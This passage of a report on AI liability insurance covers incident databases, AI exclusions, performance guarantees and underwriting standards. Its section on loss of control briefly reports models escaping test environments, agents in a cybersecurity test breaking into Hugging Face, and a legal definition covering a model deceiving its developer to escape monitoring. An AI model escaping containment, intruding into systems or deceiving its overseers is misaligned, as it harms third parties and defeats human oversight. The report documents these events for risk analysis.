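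Insurers could get better evidence whenever they introduce a new requirement. If an insurer demands multi-factor authentication at every renewal from July onward, customers who renew in July must adopt it about 11 months before those who renew the following June. The renewal date probably has little to do with the quality of a company's security, so the difference in claims between the two groups would roughly show the requirement's effect. An AI insurer could do the same with the first test it requires. But at 1.5 incidents a year per 100 companies, even 1,000 customers in each group would have only about 15 incidents without the requirement and perhaps 10 with it. That difference could easily be due to chance, so several insurers would have to introduce the same requirement and combine their results.

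## What data on AI losses exist and who can see them

Cyber insurers usually know when a customer has been attacked, even if they never learn why the attack succeeded. AI insurers often don't know when a customer's AI has failed, because a chatbot's wrong answer is harder to notice than an attack that locks files. They can consult public lists of incidents and lawsuits, but most entries have little to do with a business like the travel company.

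### Public incidents and lawsuits

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports, and the lawsuits from the Database of AI Litigation. The paper traces these cases to six causes: model errors, security holes, misuse of information or copyrighted work, violations of people's rights, fraud, and bad management. Romanosky also led the study of cyber insurers' filings and co-wrote the report by Trout and colleagues.

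The incident and lawsuit records look very different. Of the incidents, 599 (84%) involved misinformation and deepfakes, while 150 of the lawsuits (60%) were about intellectual property or how developers had trained their models (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*).

Deployers "barely register in the data yet", according to Sellers (2026) in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*. They hardly appear in deepfake incidents or copyright suits, because a criminal who fakes an executive's voice is not a deployer with a liability policy, and copyright holders mostly sue the company that trained the model. Even if every incident and lawsuit outside those two groups involved a deployer, insurers would have only 213 records to cover every industry and every kind of failure.

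Deployers' systems may fail often even if few failures are reported, because journalists will write about a fake video of a politician but not about most refund disputes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most reported incidents harmed people who had not used the system, and warned that reporting bias may hide how common different harms are.

The totals also depend heavily on what the collectors count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD uses language models to sort clusters of news articles and defines an incident slightly differently. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near misses, many of which would never cost an insurer anything. A third collection, the MIT AI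 Incident Tracker, has 1,498 incidents in the version that *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes. It includes older kinds of AI, and 21% of its entries concern failures or limitations of the AI system itself.

Counts of lawsuits also differ. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. That is nearly three times RAND's total. Patent and copyright cases made up only 23% of the lawsuits Gallagher Re found.

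An insurer can't easily predict lawsuits from incidents. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared the AI Incident Database with opinions from US federal courts. Intellectual property made up 29% of the opinions, but the closest incident category had two entries, or 0.2% of the incidents. System failures made up 26% of the incidents and had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Opinions are also an incomplete record of lawsuits, since parties often settle before a judge writes one.

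Careful coding can't supply details that the original reports leave out. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, requires coders to support every label with a word-for-word quotation or write "unknown" if they can't find one. It treats harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, and in 112 of them the news coverage was too vague for the researchers to assign one of the two kinds of harm they were recording. An insurer would need much more detail, including what the system was told to do and what the mistake cost.

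### Incidents per unit of use

A growing number of incidents could mean that AI is becoming less safe or that people are using it more. The anesthesia researchers had the same problem when they knew the number of injuries but not the number of operations. Trout and colleagues try to solve it with separate indexes for incidents and usage. They estimate that incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%.

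From 2023 to 2025, the number of incidents doubled each year (100% growth), while usage multiplied by 4.5 each year (350% growth). Over the two years, incidents quadrupled and usage grew about twentyfold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%.

Trout and colleagues have doubts about their own measure. They recalculate it with one data series left out, then two, to see how much the result depends on each. They also discuss biases in both indexes and whether the ratio measures what it is supposed to.

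The ratio could mislead. Suppose the public record captured 10% of incidents in 2023 but only 5% in 2025, because news outlets had stopped covering chatbot mistakes. The true ratio would then have fallen by 60% instead of 80%. Late reports have a similar effect. Atherton (2025), in a roundup for the AI Incident Database, notes that some events come to light or enter the database well after they happen, so the latest year's count may still grow. Usage is also hard to measure. A company that has an agent write internal code adds a lot of usage without exposing any customers to the agent.

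The MIT tracker shows a similar trend, with 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, or growth of about 59% a year. Assuming the same usage growth as for the first count, reported incidents per unit of use would have fallen by about 87%. This makes it more likely that the reported rate did fall, but both counts rely on public reports and could miss the same incidents.

The ratio also doesn't measure what each incident costs. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more serious, and point to the change from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits in 2025. If the average cost per incident rose fivefold, it would cancel the 80% improvement. They conclude that AI agents are becoming harder to insure, despite the falling ratio. AIUC has something to gain from both findings, since the falling ratio makes AI insurance look feasible and the more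 serious incidents make it look necessary.

### Losses that leave no record

Some failures go unnoticed. If the travel company's agent wrongly tells 100 customers that they can't have a refund, many will believe it and give up, which saves the company money. An agent that promises too much causes disputes, so insurers are more likely to hear about false promises than wrongful refusals.

When customers complain about a failure, the company may settle privately on condition that they keep quiet, so the public may never learn of it. If the cost is below the deductible, the company has little reason to tell its insurer either.

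Public records also rarely give a dollar amount. The MIT tracker has 30 severity ratings for each incident, but they only rank incidents, so an insurer can't tell from them whether one cost $20,000 or $2 million. The clearest figures are for crime, and they don't help an insurer price coverage for an AI agent that issues refunds. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 when a deepfake video call fooled an employee, and the FBI put the cost of AI-related cybercrime to Americans at $893 million in 2025.

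Insurers' files are more likely to contain costs, but they often don't identify AI as the cause. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, yet AI isn't among the 20 largest causes in claims data. Allianz says insurers record many AI losses under cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' insurance, which covers executives who are sued over how they ran a company. It also says most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI claims. This explanation is plausible, although Allianz sells this insurance and has a reason to stress hidden losses.

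Allianz is building a system to classify claims by cause, and it separates four kinds of AI loss:

- An AI system causes the harm directly. In one case, a crash victim claimed that a truck's driver-assistance system had missed a vehicle in its blind spot.
- The loss comes from how a company manages or describes its AI. Shareholders may sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do, which lawyers call AI washing.
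- Criminals use AI to make fraud or cyberattacks more effective.
- A company relies so much on AI that an ordinary failure becomes worse. After an outage at a large retailer, warehouse staff had to go back to paper and picked the wrong products.

Only the first kind is a good target for a performance evaluation. Testers could have examined the retailer's forecasting system for months and found nothing wrong, because the problem was the outage and the lack of a good backup plan. If insurers labeled all four kinds simply as "AI", they would have more data but still wouldn't know whether better test scores meant fewer claims.

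The losses also spread across different policies. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM give four examples: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. They say each would involve different policies but don't name them, as Hinton reports in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026).

### What a usable record needs

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), suggests a common way to classify incidents and near misses. The classification would cover the source and type of failure, its consequences, how long it took to detect, the system's configuration and suppliers, the safeguard that limited the loss, and what the company changed afterwards.

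This would be a big improvement on a news report, but insurers would need more to set a price. AIUC's list has a category for financial loss but doesn't ask for the amount. A record that insurers could use for both pricing and testing would need at least these fields:

- the date, and what the system did wrong
- the model and its version, with the instructions, tools and permissions it had at the time
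- the likely cause, and the evidence for it
- how someone discovered the failure, and how long that took
- which safeguards were switched on, and which of them worked
- the full cost, separating compensation, legal fees and the company's own repairs
- how much the company used the system during the same period
- the system's most recent test results before the incident

Insurers also need the last two fields from customers that had no incidents, to check whether high test scores go with fewer losses.

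AIUC recommends using logs of the agent's actions, the permissions it used and any human approvals as evidence of what went wrong, rather than the model's displayed reasoning, which may not reflect the steps the model took. An adjuster who relied on that reasoning could blame the model for a mistake in the company's instructions.

The record should include near misses too. If a spending limit stops the travel company's agent from refunding $50,000 to a stranger, nobody files a claim, but the insurer learns that the limit works. Near misses are probably far more common than large losses.

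Public reports support only rougher judgments about safeguards. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, classified 357 incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. Kenneally judged that no standard cyber control, such as multi-factor authentication, would have prevented or much reduced the harm in 329 of them (92%), as Hinton reports in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (2026). The exact share depends on one person's judgment and on which incidents made the news. But multi-factor authentication can't stop an AI agent from inventing a refund policy, so insurers can't just reuse their cyber questionnaires.

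### Why insurers might keep claims to themselves

A travel company that uses an AI agent has the agent's logs and customer complaints, the model provider knows how much the company uses the model, and the insurer has the claims file. Someone would have to combine all three to calculate how often the agent causes losses, and then do the same for many other companies.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law to the extent that states regulate it, and insurers have long used this exemption to share records of past losses through organizations such as the Insurance Services Office (ISO). The exemption doesn't cover boycotts, coercion or intimidation. In *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court held that insurers may jointly insist on particular policy terms, but that refusing unrelated business to force those terms on others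 can be a boycott. Insurers that jointly adopted a pass mark for AI would therefore have to be careful about how they enforced it.

The bigger obstacle is commercial. Suppose one insurer finds from 300 claims that having a person approve refunds cuts losses in half. It can offer a discount to companies that do this and win the best customers, while its rivals keep charging everyone the same. If it shares the data, it loses that advantage. New insurers would gain the most from a pool, but they have no claims to contribute.

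Trout and colleagues reply that the advantage won't last, because AI changes fast. If claims records lost half their value every eight months, they would keep only an eighth of it after two years. An insurer might then rather see everyone's recent claims than keep its own old ones private. AIUC itself is a young company and would probably gain more from a pool than a large insurer would.

This argument is only partly convincing, because data that age quickly are also less valuable to share. Some figures, such as the cost of a lawsuit and the share of failures that lead to claims, may stay useful for years, and insurers have the most reason to keep those secret.

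Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to build a shared database like that of CyberAcuView, the cyber insurers' data company, and to combine public incidents with policyholders' private records. Reinsurers could help by asking insurers to record losses in the same format.

### Reports to governments

Governments can also require companies to report incidents. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities, under rules that take effect in stages. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report, but 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful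 general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries that result from a stolen model or from loss of control over one. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

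Insurers have no right to read either set of reports. EU authorities must protect confidential business information, and SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines and anonymizes the details, so an insurer might learn how many incidents occurred but not which safeguards failed.

The laws also cover the wrong events for most AI insurance. An AI agent that handles refunds is not normally a high-risk system, and falsely promising a customer a $400 refund isn't a serious incident. Insurers of ordinary businesses need reports of thousands of small failures, but these laws will produce a few reports of very bad ones.

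To fill some of the gap, Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. They would also make disclosure of severe incidents mandatory. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also proposes a NIST database. Both proposals are modeled on aviation, where pilots report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. Such reports help identify causes, but because they are voluntary, nobody can use them to calculate how often something goes wrong.

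### Waymo's insurance claims

Driverless cars are the best example of using insurance claims to measure an AI system's safety. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare liability claims against its cars with claims against human drivers. Their first comparison, in 2023, covered 3.8 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 4.3 bodily injury claims over that distance, and Waymo had none. By the rule of three, a count of zero is compatible with an expected count of up to 3, so Waymo's true claim rate could have been as little as 30% below that of human drivers.

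The next comparison, in 2024, covered 25.3 million miles and gave a much clearer answer. Swiss Re's figures for human drivers came from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles, adjusted for the places where Waymo operated:

| Type of claim | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

Two injury claims are far fewer than the 1,082 that actuaries often want before they fully trust a claims record, but they were enough for Swiss Re to show that Waymo's claim rate was much lower than that of human drivers. A standard 95% range for a count of two runs from about 0.2 to 7.2. Even with 7.2 claims, Waymo would have had 72% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

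Human drivers often have older cars without automatic braking, so Waymo and Swiss Re separately compared Waymo's cars with recent models. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86% and 90%. Waymo's employees helped write the study, and the company benefits from the result. A later Waymo study, which used crash reports instead of claims and covered 56.7 million miles, also found large reductions, including 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

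An AI agent's insurer would find this hard to copy. Miles are a natural measure of exposure, people usually notice a crash, and the cars record what happened. Waymo builds the driving system and runs the service, so the kind of dispute that the travel company might have with its model provider is less likely. Insurers also had decades of claims against human drivers to use as a comparison. Most companies don't know how many claims their human staff cause per million customer conversations, so they couldn't tell whether an agent was better or worse.

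The Waymo study is weaker evidence that claims data would standardize tests. Swiss Re didn't need a common driving test, because the claims showed how the cars had performed. To find out whether a test predicts claims, insurers would need data from several driverless car companies with different test scores and millions of miles each. The study's results also came only after the cars had driven 25 million miles on public roads, so nobody could have used them to decide whether the cars were safe enough to start.

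### Loss of control and other harms without claims

For the most severe risks, insurers have no claims to study. One such risk is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Four years without a catastrophe of this kind provide almost no reassurance. If the chance were the same each year, that record would be compatible, at the 95% level, with an annual chance as high as 53%. The actual chance could be much lower, but four years without claims are too few to show that.

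Less severe incidents have already happened. Allianz mentions laboratory tests in which models escaped their test environments and broke into live systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over the attack. Investigators can learn from such a break-in how the agents got out and which safeguards failed, but they can't reliably estimate the cost of a disaster from the cost of one break-in.

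*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes using imagined events instead. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer could, for example, describe an attack on a power grid and roughly estimate its severity by adding up the damaged equipment, lost business and injuries. The estimated frequency would still depend on expert judgment, and changing it from once in 1,000 years to once in 100 years would make the expected loss ten times larger.

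Trout and colleagues accept that ordinary insurance can't absorb risks of this size and suggest government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers it covers. Rajiv Dattani, a co-author from AIUC, develops the idea of a mutual insurer in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026). The mutual would review its members' incidents, so developers could learn from one another's near misses without waiting for anyone to file a claim.

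## What early AI insurance policies cover and what evidence they require

Many insurers have responded to the shortage of loss data by excluding AI-related losses from their existing policies. Fewer sell policies made for AI, and those that do ask applicants for quite different kinds of evidence.

### The exclusions of January 2026

Many American general liability policies use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO). In July 2025, ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, for use from January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and slander. Form CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. Form CG 35 08 applies to coverage for products and finished work, such as a roof that fails after the contractor has left.

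ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, is very short. It excludes coverage for injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as a machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses".

These forms would make little difference to claims over the travel company's false refund promises, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover purely financial losses. They would matter if the agent told a guest with a nut allergy that a hotel's breakfast was safe.

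The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for professional liability policies and for policies that protect directors and the managers of benefit plans. It excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", an association of independent insurance agents. It also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI (Insurance Journal, 2026). Under this wording, the travel company would have no cover for its refund agent, and perhaps none for a brochure that a freelancer had secretly written with a chatbot.

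It is hard to tell how many policies contain generative AI exclusions. By the end of July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). But an insurer that files one form in 40 states probably accounts for 40 records. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the AI exclusion filings in the first months of the year.

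Insurers also don't have to use a form that is in force. They often file forms to keep their options open, and attach them to some customers' policies but not others. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at ISO's parent company, Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo, a startup that sells AI insurance, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo gains customers when they do.

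Competition may discourage some insurers from excluding AI, since a policy with that exclusion is less attractive to a business that uses AI throughout its operations. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead adding wording that explicitly covers AI.

### Disputes over "arising out of"

Suppose an engineer uses AI to help prepare a drawing, colleagues check and approve it, and an error in the drawing later causes part of the building to collapse. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the insurer could still argue that the loss arose out of generative AI. Rosanes makes the same point about a contractor who uses AI for a single cost estimate on an otherwise ordinary job. The wording refers to a claim's connection to AI without specifying how much of the work AI must have done.

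The definition will cause arguments too. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes thousands of defective products on a production line. Most people wouldn't call such a system generative, but an insurer might say that its "pass" or "fail" answer for each product is a response.

No leading court case has settled how to read the exclusions, according to Insurance Journal. American courts usually resolve ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor. For now, one insurer might pay for the collapsed building as an ordinary construction claim while another denies the claim under an AI exclusion. Their claims records would then differ for reasons unrelated to how often AI fails.

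### Why insurers don't test what they exclude

If an insurer excludes a travel company's AI refund agent from coverage, it expects to pay nothing however many false promises the agent makes, so it would waste money by testing the agent or giving a discount for a good score. The insurer also collects less loss data, because a company that knows it isn't covered is unlikely to file a claim, and without a claim the insurer has no record of what the failure cost.

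Silent cover, where a policy neither mentions nor excludes AI, gives insurers a little more reason to test customers' systems, since they may have to pay for AI failures. But Munich Re's *Mind the Gap* says it is unsettled how existing policies apply to those failures. An insurer worried about this uncertainty can add an exclusion to thousands of policies far more cheaply than it can test thousands of customers' systems.

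Exclusions could still lead to testing indirectly. Analysts cited by Big "I" expect some insurers to make exceptions for "disclosed and auditable AI use". Those insurers would have to decide what counts as auditable, and customers seeking an exception would have to provide evidence that they qualify.

Companies that lose their cover may also buy a separate AI policy, much as they bought cyber insurance after insurers excluded hacking from older policies. But Kenneally, who sells evidence to underwriters, told Hinton in November 2026 that most companies had not yet bought AI-specific policies.

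### A performance guarantee from premium to payout

Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, under a brand now called aiSure. In the usual arrangement, a company that sells an AI tool promises its customers a certain level of accuracy and pays them if the tool falls short. Munich Re then reimburses the seller.

One early customer was TWAICE, a German company whose software estimates the health of electric car batteries. According to Carrier Management (2022), TWAICE's customers would receive eight times what they had paid if an estimate was off by more than 2%. The article describes this as eight times the price of the battery, but eight times the software fee seems more likely.

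Since February 2026 the insurer Mosaic has sold a similar policy with Munich Re, with a limit of 15 million euros or dollars. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* mentions a fraud detection tool that promises to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. With invented figures for everything except the 98%, such a policy could work like this:

1. The seller promises an online shop that the tool will catch at least 98% of fraudulent payments each month. If it doesn't, the seller owes the shop $100,000.
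2. The seller gives the insurer records of the tool's past predictions and of which payments turned out to be fraudulent. In an average month it caught 98.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points.
3. The insurer estimates how much the monthly score will vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the target is 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and the tool will miss it in about 6.7% of months.
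4. The expected loss is 12 × 0.067 × $100,000, or about $80,000 a year. The insurer adds its costs and profit to get the premium.
5. In March the shop has 1,000 fraudulent payments and the tool catches 975. The score is 97.5%, so the insurer pays $100,000. Nobody has to sue.

Small changes to these assumptions have a large effect on the price:

| Change | Months below target | Expected annual loss |
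|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | $80,000 |
| Seller promises 97.5% instead of 98% | 0.3% | $3,600 |
| Standard deviation is 0.2 points instead of 0.4 | 0.1% | $1,600 |
| Average falls to 98.2% | 31% | $370,000 |

A steady tool is therefore much cheaper to insure than an erratic one with the same average performance. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the premium depends on a model's quality and how stable its performance is. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, says the company reviews stress tests, how performance varies over time and between subsets of cases, and how the customer trains, monitors and updates the model.

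Prosiegel emphasizes the danger in the last row of the table. Criminals may change their methods after the insurer has set its price, so that past data no longer describe the tool's performance. If the seller had made the same promise to 40 shops, a single change could make the tool fail at all of them in the same month, and the insurer would owe $4 million.

The contract for a shop with little fraud would need a longer measuring period or a lower target, because a tool that meets the target on average can still miss it in some months by chance. At a shop with 100 fraudulent payments a month, a tool that catches 98.6% on average will miss the 98% target about one month in six.

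With a performance guarantee, the insurer doesn't have to guess how many of the refund agent's failures will lead to claims, which is the most uncertain step in pricing the policy. Payment depends on the test score, so the insurer has good reason to check how the seller measures it. The insurer and the seller also have to agree in advance on what counts as a failure.

But a tool can meet its target and still cost the shop a lot of money if it catches 99 small frauds and misses one worth $200,000. Munich Re also describes a version of the policy that covers the loss from a missed fraud. Its payouts match the shop's losses more closely, but the size of each claim is harder to predict.

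The method works best when someone eventually learns the right answer. For example, a bank finds out that a payment was fraudulent, a house sells for a certain price, or an engineer removes a battery and tests it. The travel company would need people to check a large sample of the agent's promises against the company's refund policy, and the insurer would have to trust those people or send its own reviewers.

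Some guarantees also require comparing the AI with a human. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a bank that uses AI to value houses. Munich Re pays if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made, so someone must decide what figure a competent valuer would have given.

Performance guarantees give sellers a strong reason to measure their systems properly, but they don't create a common test. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the threshold is "not a one-size-fits-all number" and depends on the model and the promise. One seller of fraud detection might promise that 95% of its alerts will be correct, while another might guarantee a different measure, and a buyer couldn't tell from the two guarantees which tool was better.

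### Audits, lawsuits, scores and live monitoring

Liability policies for AI pay when someone makes a claim against the policyholder, so their sellers need other evidence. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what insurers say publicly, provides most of the details below. The details about Testudo come from Big "I", those about Klaimee from Klaimee itself and Coverager's *Klaimee raises $5.5 million*, and those about Harbor from Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

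| Seller | What it pays for | Evidence or monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Failure to reach an agreed level of accuracy | Past predictions compared with real outcomes |
| Armilla | Model errors and failures of AI agents | For its product warranty, published lists of AI threats |
| AIUC | Agents' false answers, infringement and data leaks | An audit against AIUC-1, its own standard |
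| Testudo | Lawsuits over AI errors, infringement, injury or data leaks | Tracks AI lawsuits; promises no "invasive, time-consuming audits" |
| HSB | AI liability for small businesses | Published lists of AI threats |
| Klaimee | Incidents in which an agent acts on its own | A risk score based partly on a scan of public data |
| Harbor | The risk left after it blocks an agent's bad actions | Live monitoring of every agent |

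The highest published limits are $25 million for Armilla and $50 million for AIUC. Either amount would easily cover a refund dispute, but not a disaster on the scale of a power grid failure.

The policies also have different gaps. According to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*, Mosaic's policy leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to cyber and professional liability insurance. Testudo planned to decline companies that sell AI systems or customize a model to build one. It would cover the travel company if that company bought a finished refund agent, but probably not the company that built the agent. Testudo would therefore have no direct influence over the companies best placed to fix a faulty agent.

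Klaimee's cover could discourage human approval of an agent's actions, which is a useful safeguard. If the cover pays only when an agent acts on its own, a travel company that has an employee approve each refund might lose it, depending on the policy's exact wording.

Other insurers add AI coverage to policies they already sell. Google Cloud's Risk Protection Program, which offers insurance from Chubb, Beazley and Munich Re to Google's cloud customers, gained an AI endorsement in May 2025. Its public materials do not name individual threats, so a customer can't tell from them whether the endorsement covers a chatbot's false answer. The Geneva Association notes that these additions often come with conditions or with lower limits for AI losses than for the rest of the policy.

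Several of the specialists don't pay most claims themselves. Leung and colleagues describe Armilla, AIUC and Testudo as managing general agents, which select customers and set terms on behalf of insurers that provide the money. Such agents typically earn commissions on premiums, so they can profit from a policy that loses the insurer money. They risk losing the insurer's backing if claims are high, but because there have been few claims so far, the insurer may take years to notice a weak test.

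AIUC sells both the standard and the insurance. This could improve the standard, because AIUC would see which certified agents later caused claims, but it could also tempt AIUC to keep the audit easy enough for customers to pass.

Harbor's approach would in principle produce the best data. An insurer that watches every action can count failures, near misses and total use. The anesthesia researchers lacked the last of these, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. The insurer can also stop a $50,000 refund before it is paid. But Harbor would lose money if it wrongly allowed a refund and probably nothing if it wrongly blocked one, so the travel company's honest customers might wait longer for their refunds.

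### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market as of May 2026. They listed 55 threats, including false answers, deepfake fraud and attacks that hide instructions in a web page or email. They compared these with 26 products: 14 that cover AI, six older kinds of insurance and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. They used language models to help find sources. They settled disagreements by discussion, choosing the more cautious code if they still differed.

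In 969 combinations (68%), insurers had taken no visible position. Of the other 461, the coders marked 243 (53%) as covered, 127 (28%) as silent and 91 (20%) as excluded. They concluded that some insurers are adding AI cover while others remove it, and that those selling it specialize. For example, Munich Re concentrates on declining accuracy, and the cyber insurer Coalition on responding to deepfakes.

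Leung and colleagues call the 53% an upper bound because the coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public description named it, even though the contract might be narrower. The figure therefore doesn't show that insurers cover most AI losses. By this method AIUC covers 44 of the 55 threats and aiSure only 12, but aiSure's promise is much more exact. The map also gives a new product with a handful of customers the same weight as one with thousands.

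The result also depends heavily on a single row of ISO forms. The coders marked only three threats as excluded by ISO's wording, compared with 39 for Berkley's, although they say a literal reading of ISO's could exclude far more. If ISO's wording also excluded 39, the covered share would drop from a 53% majority to 49%.

They also compared the map with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered models becoming less accurate over time, which did not appear in any of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Insurers may prefer to cover risks they can measure rather than risks that cause more harm. But news outlets rarely report that a fraud detector has slowly become less accurate, so the incident records probably understate that risk.

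No public product covers the losses that would build up across many insurers if a widely used model failed, which is an especially important gap. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to respond first with special limits or exclusions for such failures, because insurers can write these into contracts without waiting for governments.

### Prices, common tests and claims records

Test results affect the price of aiSure. Michael Berger of Munich Re told Computer Weekly that the company calculates the premium from the model's robustness, and that its method works without access to the model's internals. Klaimee also says its score helps determine the price. AIUC's coverage is clearly tied to an audit, but a requirement to pass an audit doesn't by itself give a company any reason to do better than the minimum.

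These sellers accept different evidence and are not converging on one test. The travel company could offer Munich Re a year of reviewed conversations, take an audit for AIUC, let Harbor monitor its agent, or go to Testudo and avoid a long audit. Many managers would choose the quickest option, which makes strict requirements hard to impose. Cyber insurers had the same difficulty until ransomware losses made them more selective about whom they covered, and AI insurers haven't yet had losses on that scale.

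Klaimee promises an evaluation, a certificate and insurance in under 24 hours. A program could easily run an agent through 5,000 test conversations in that time, so a quick evaluation isn't necessarily a bad one. But those conversations wouldn't show what happens when real customers rely on the agent's answers.

The sellers have more in common in how they name risks. Leung and colleagues report that AIUC's standard, Armilla's warranty and HSB's small-business cover all refer to public catalogs of AI threats, written mostly by security researchers. Cyber insurers similarly relied on the card industry's standard. The catalogs could give insurers common names for failures, but those names wouldn't provide a test procedure or a pass mark.

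No company selling AI coverage has published a table of how its claims developed from year to year, which actuaries would need to judge whether the prices were right. Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability policies for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote. Mosaic's underwriter says Munich Re's aiSure has claims experience behind it, but Munich Re doesn't publish the figures. Its white paper *Insuring Generative AI* says that loss data for generative AI are limited.

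Munich Re's private records would be of limited help to other insurers. Many of its guarantees cover systems such as fraud detectors, which give short answers that someone can check later, whereas a chatbot can go wrong in far more ways. Performance guarantees also define the loss by the test score, so claims on them can't show whether a good score also means fewer lawsuits.

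## What the AI standards used in underwriting test

Underwriters rarely have time to examine every applicant's AI system, so it helps if someone else has already done it. A certificate showing that a system meets a recognized standard lets them sort applications faster. Cyber insurers sometimes rely on ISO 27001, a security standard from the International Organization for Standardization (a different ISO from the Insurance Services Office). Trout and colleagues note that an insurer may dispute a claim if the customer misrepresented its certification or let it lapse. How well a certificate predicts future losses depends on what the standard tests.

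### Having brakes and stopping in time

A control-based standard tests whether a safeguard exists, while a performance-based standard measures how well the system works. Trout and colleagues compare the first to checking whether a car has brakes and the second to checking whether it can stop within a certain distance.

Suppose two travel companies have refund agents that each make 10 false promises per 10,000 conversations. Both companies add a groundedness filter, which checks each answer against the company's own documents before the customer sees it. The first company's filter catches 95% of the false promises, leaving 0.5 per 10,000 conversations. The second company's filter catches 40%, leaving 6. Both companies would meet a control-based standard because both have a filter.

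A performance-based standard might allow at most one false promise in 5,000 realistic test conversations. This test would separate the two agents fairly well, since the better one would pass about 97% of the time and the worse one would pass by luck about 20% of the time.

Control-based requirements are still useful because companies can use them to identify what to fix, and some work with any model. A $500 cap on refunds limits the damage whether the model is good or bad, and an auditor can check it in minutes.

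### The 51 requirements of AIUC-1

AIUC launched AIUC-1 in 2025. The version of July 15, 2026 has 51 requirements in six areas:

| Area | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
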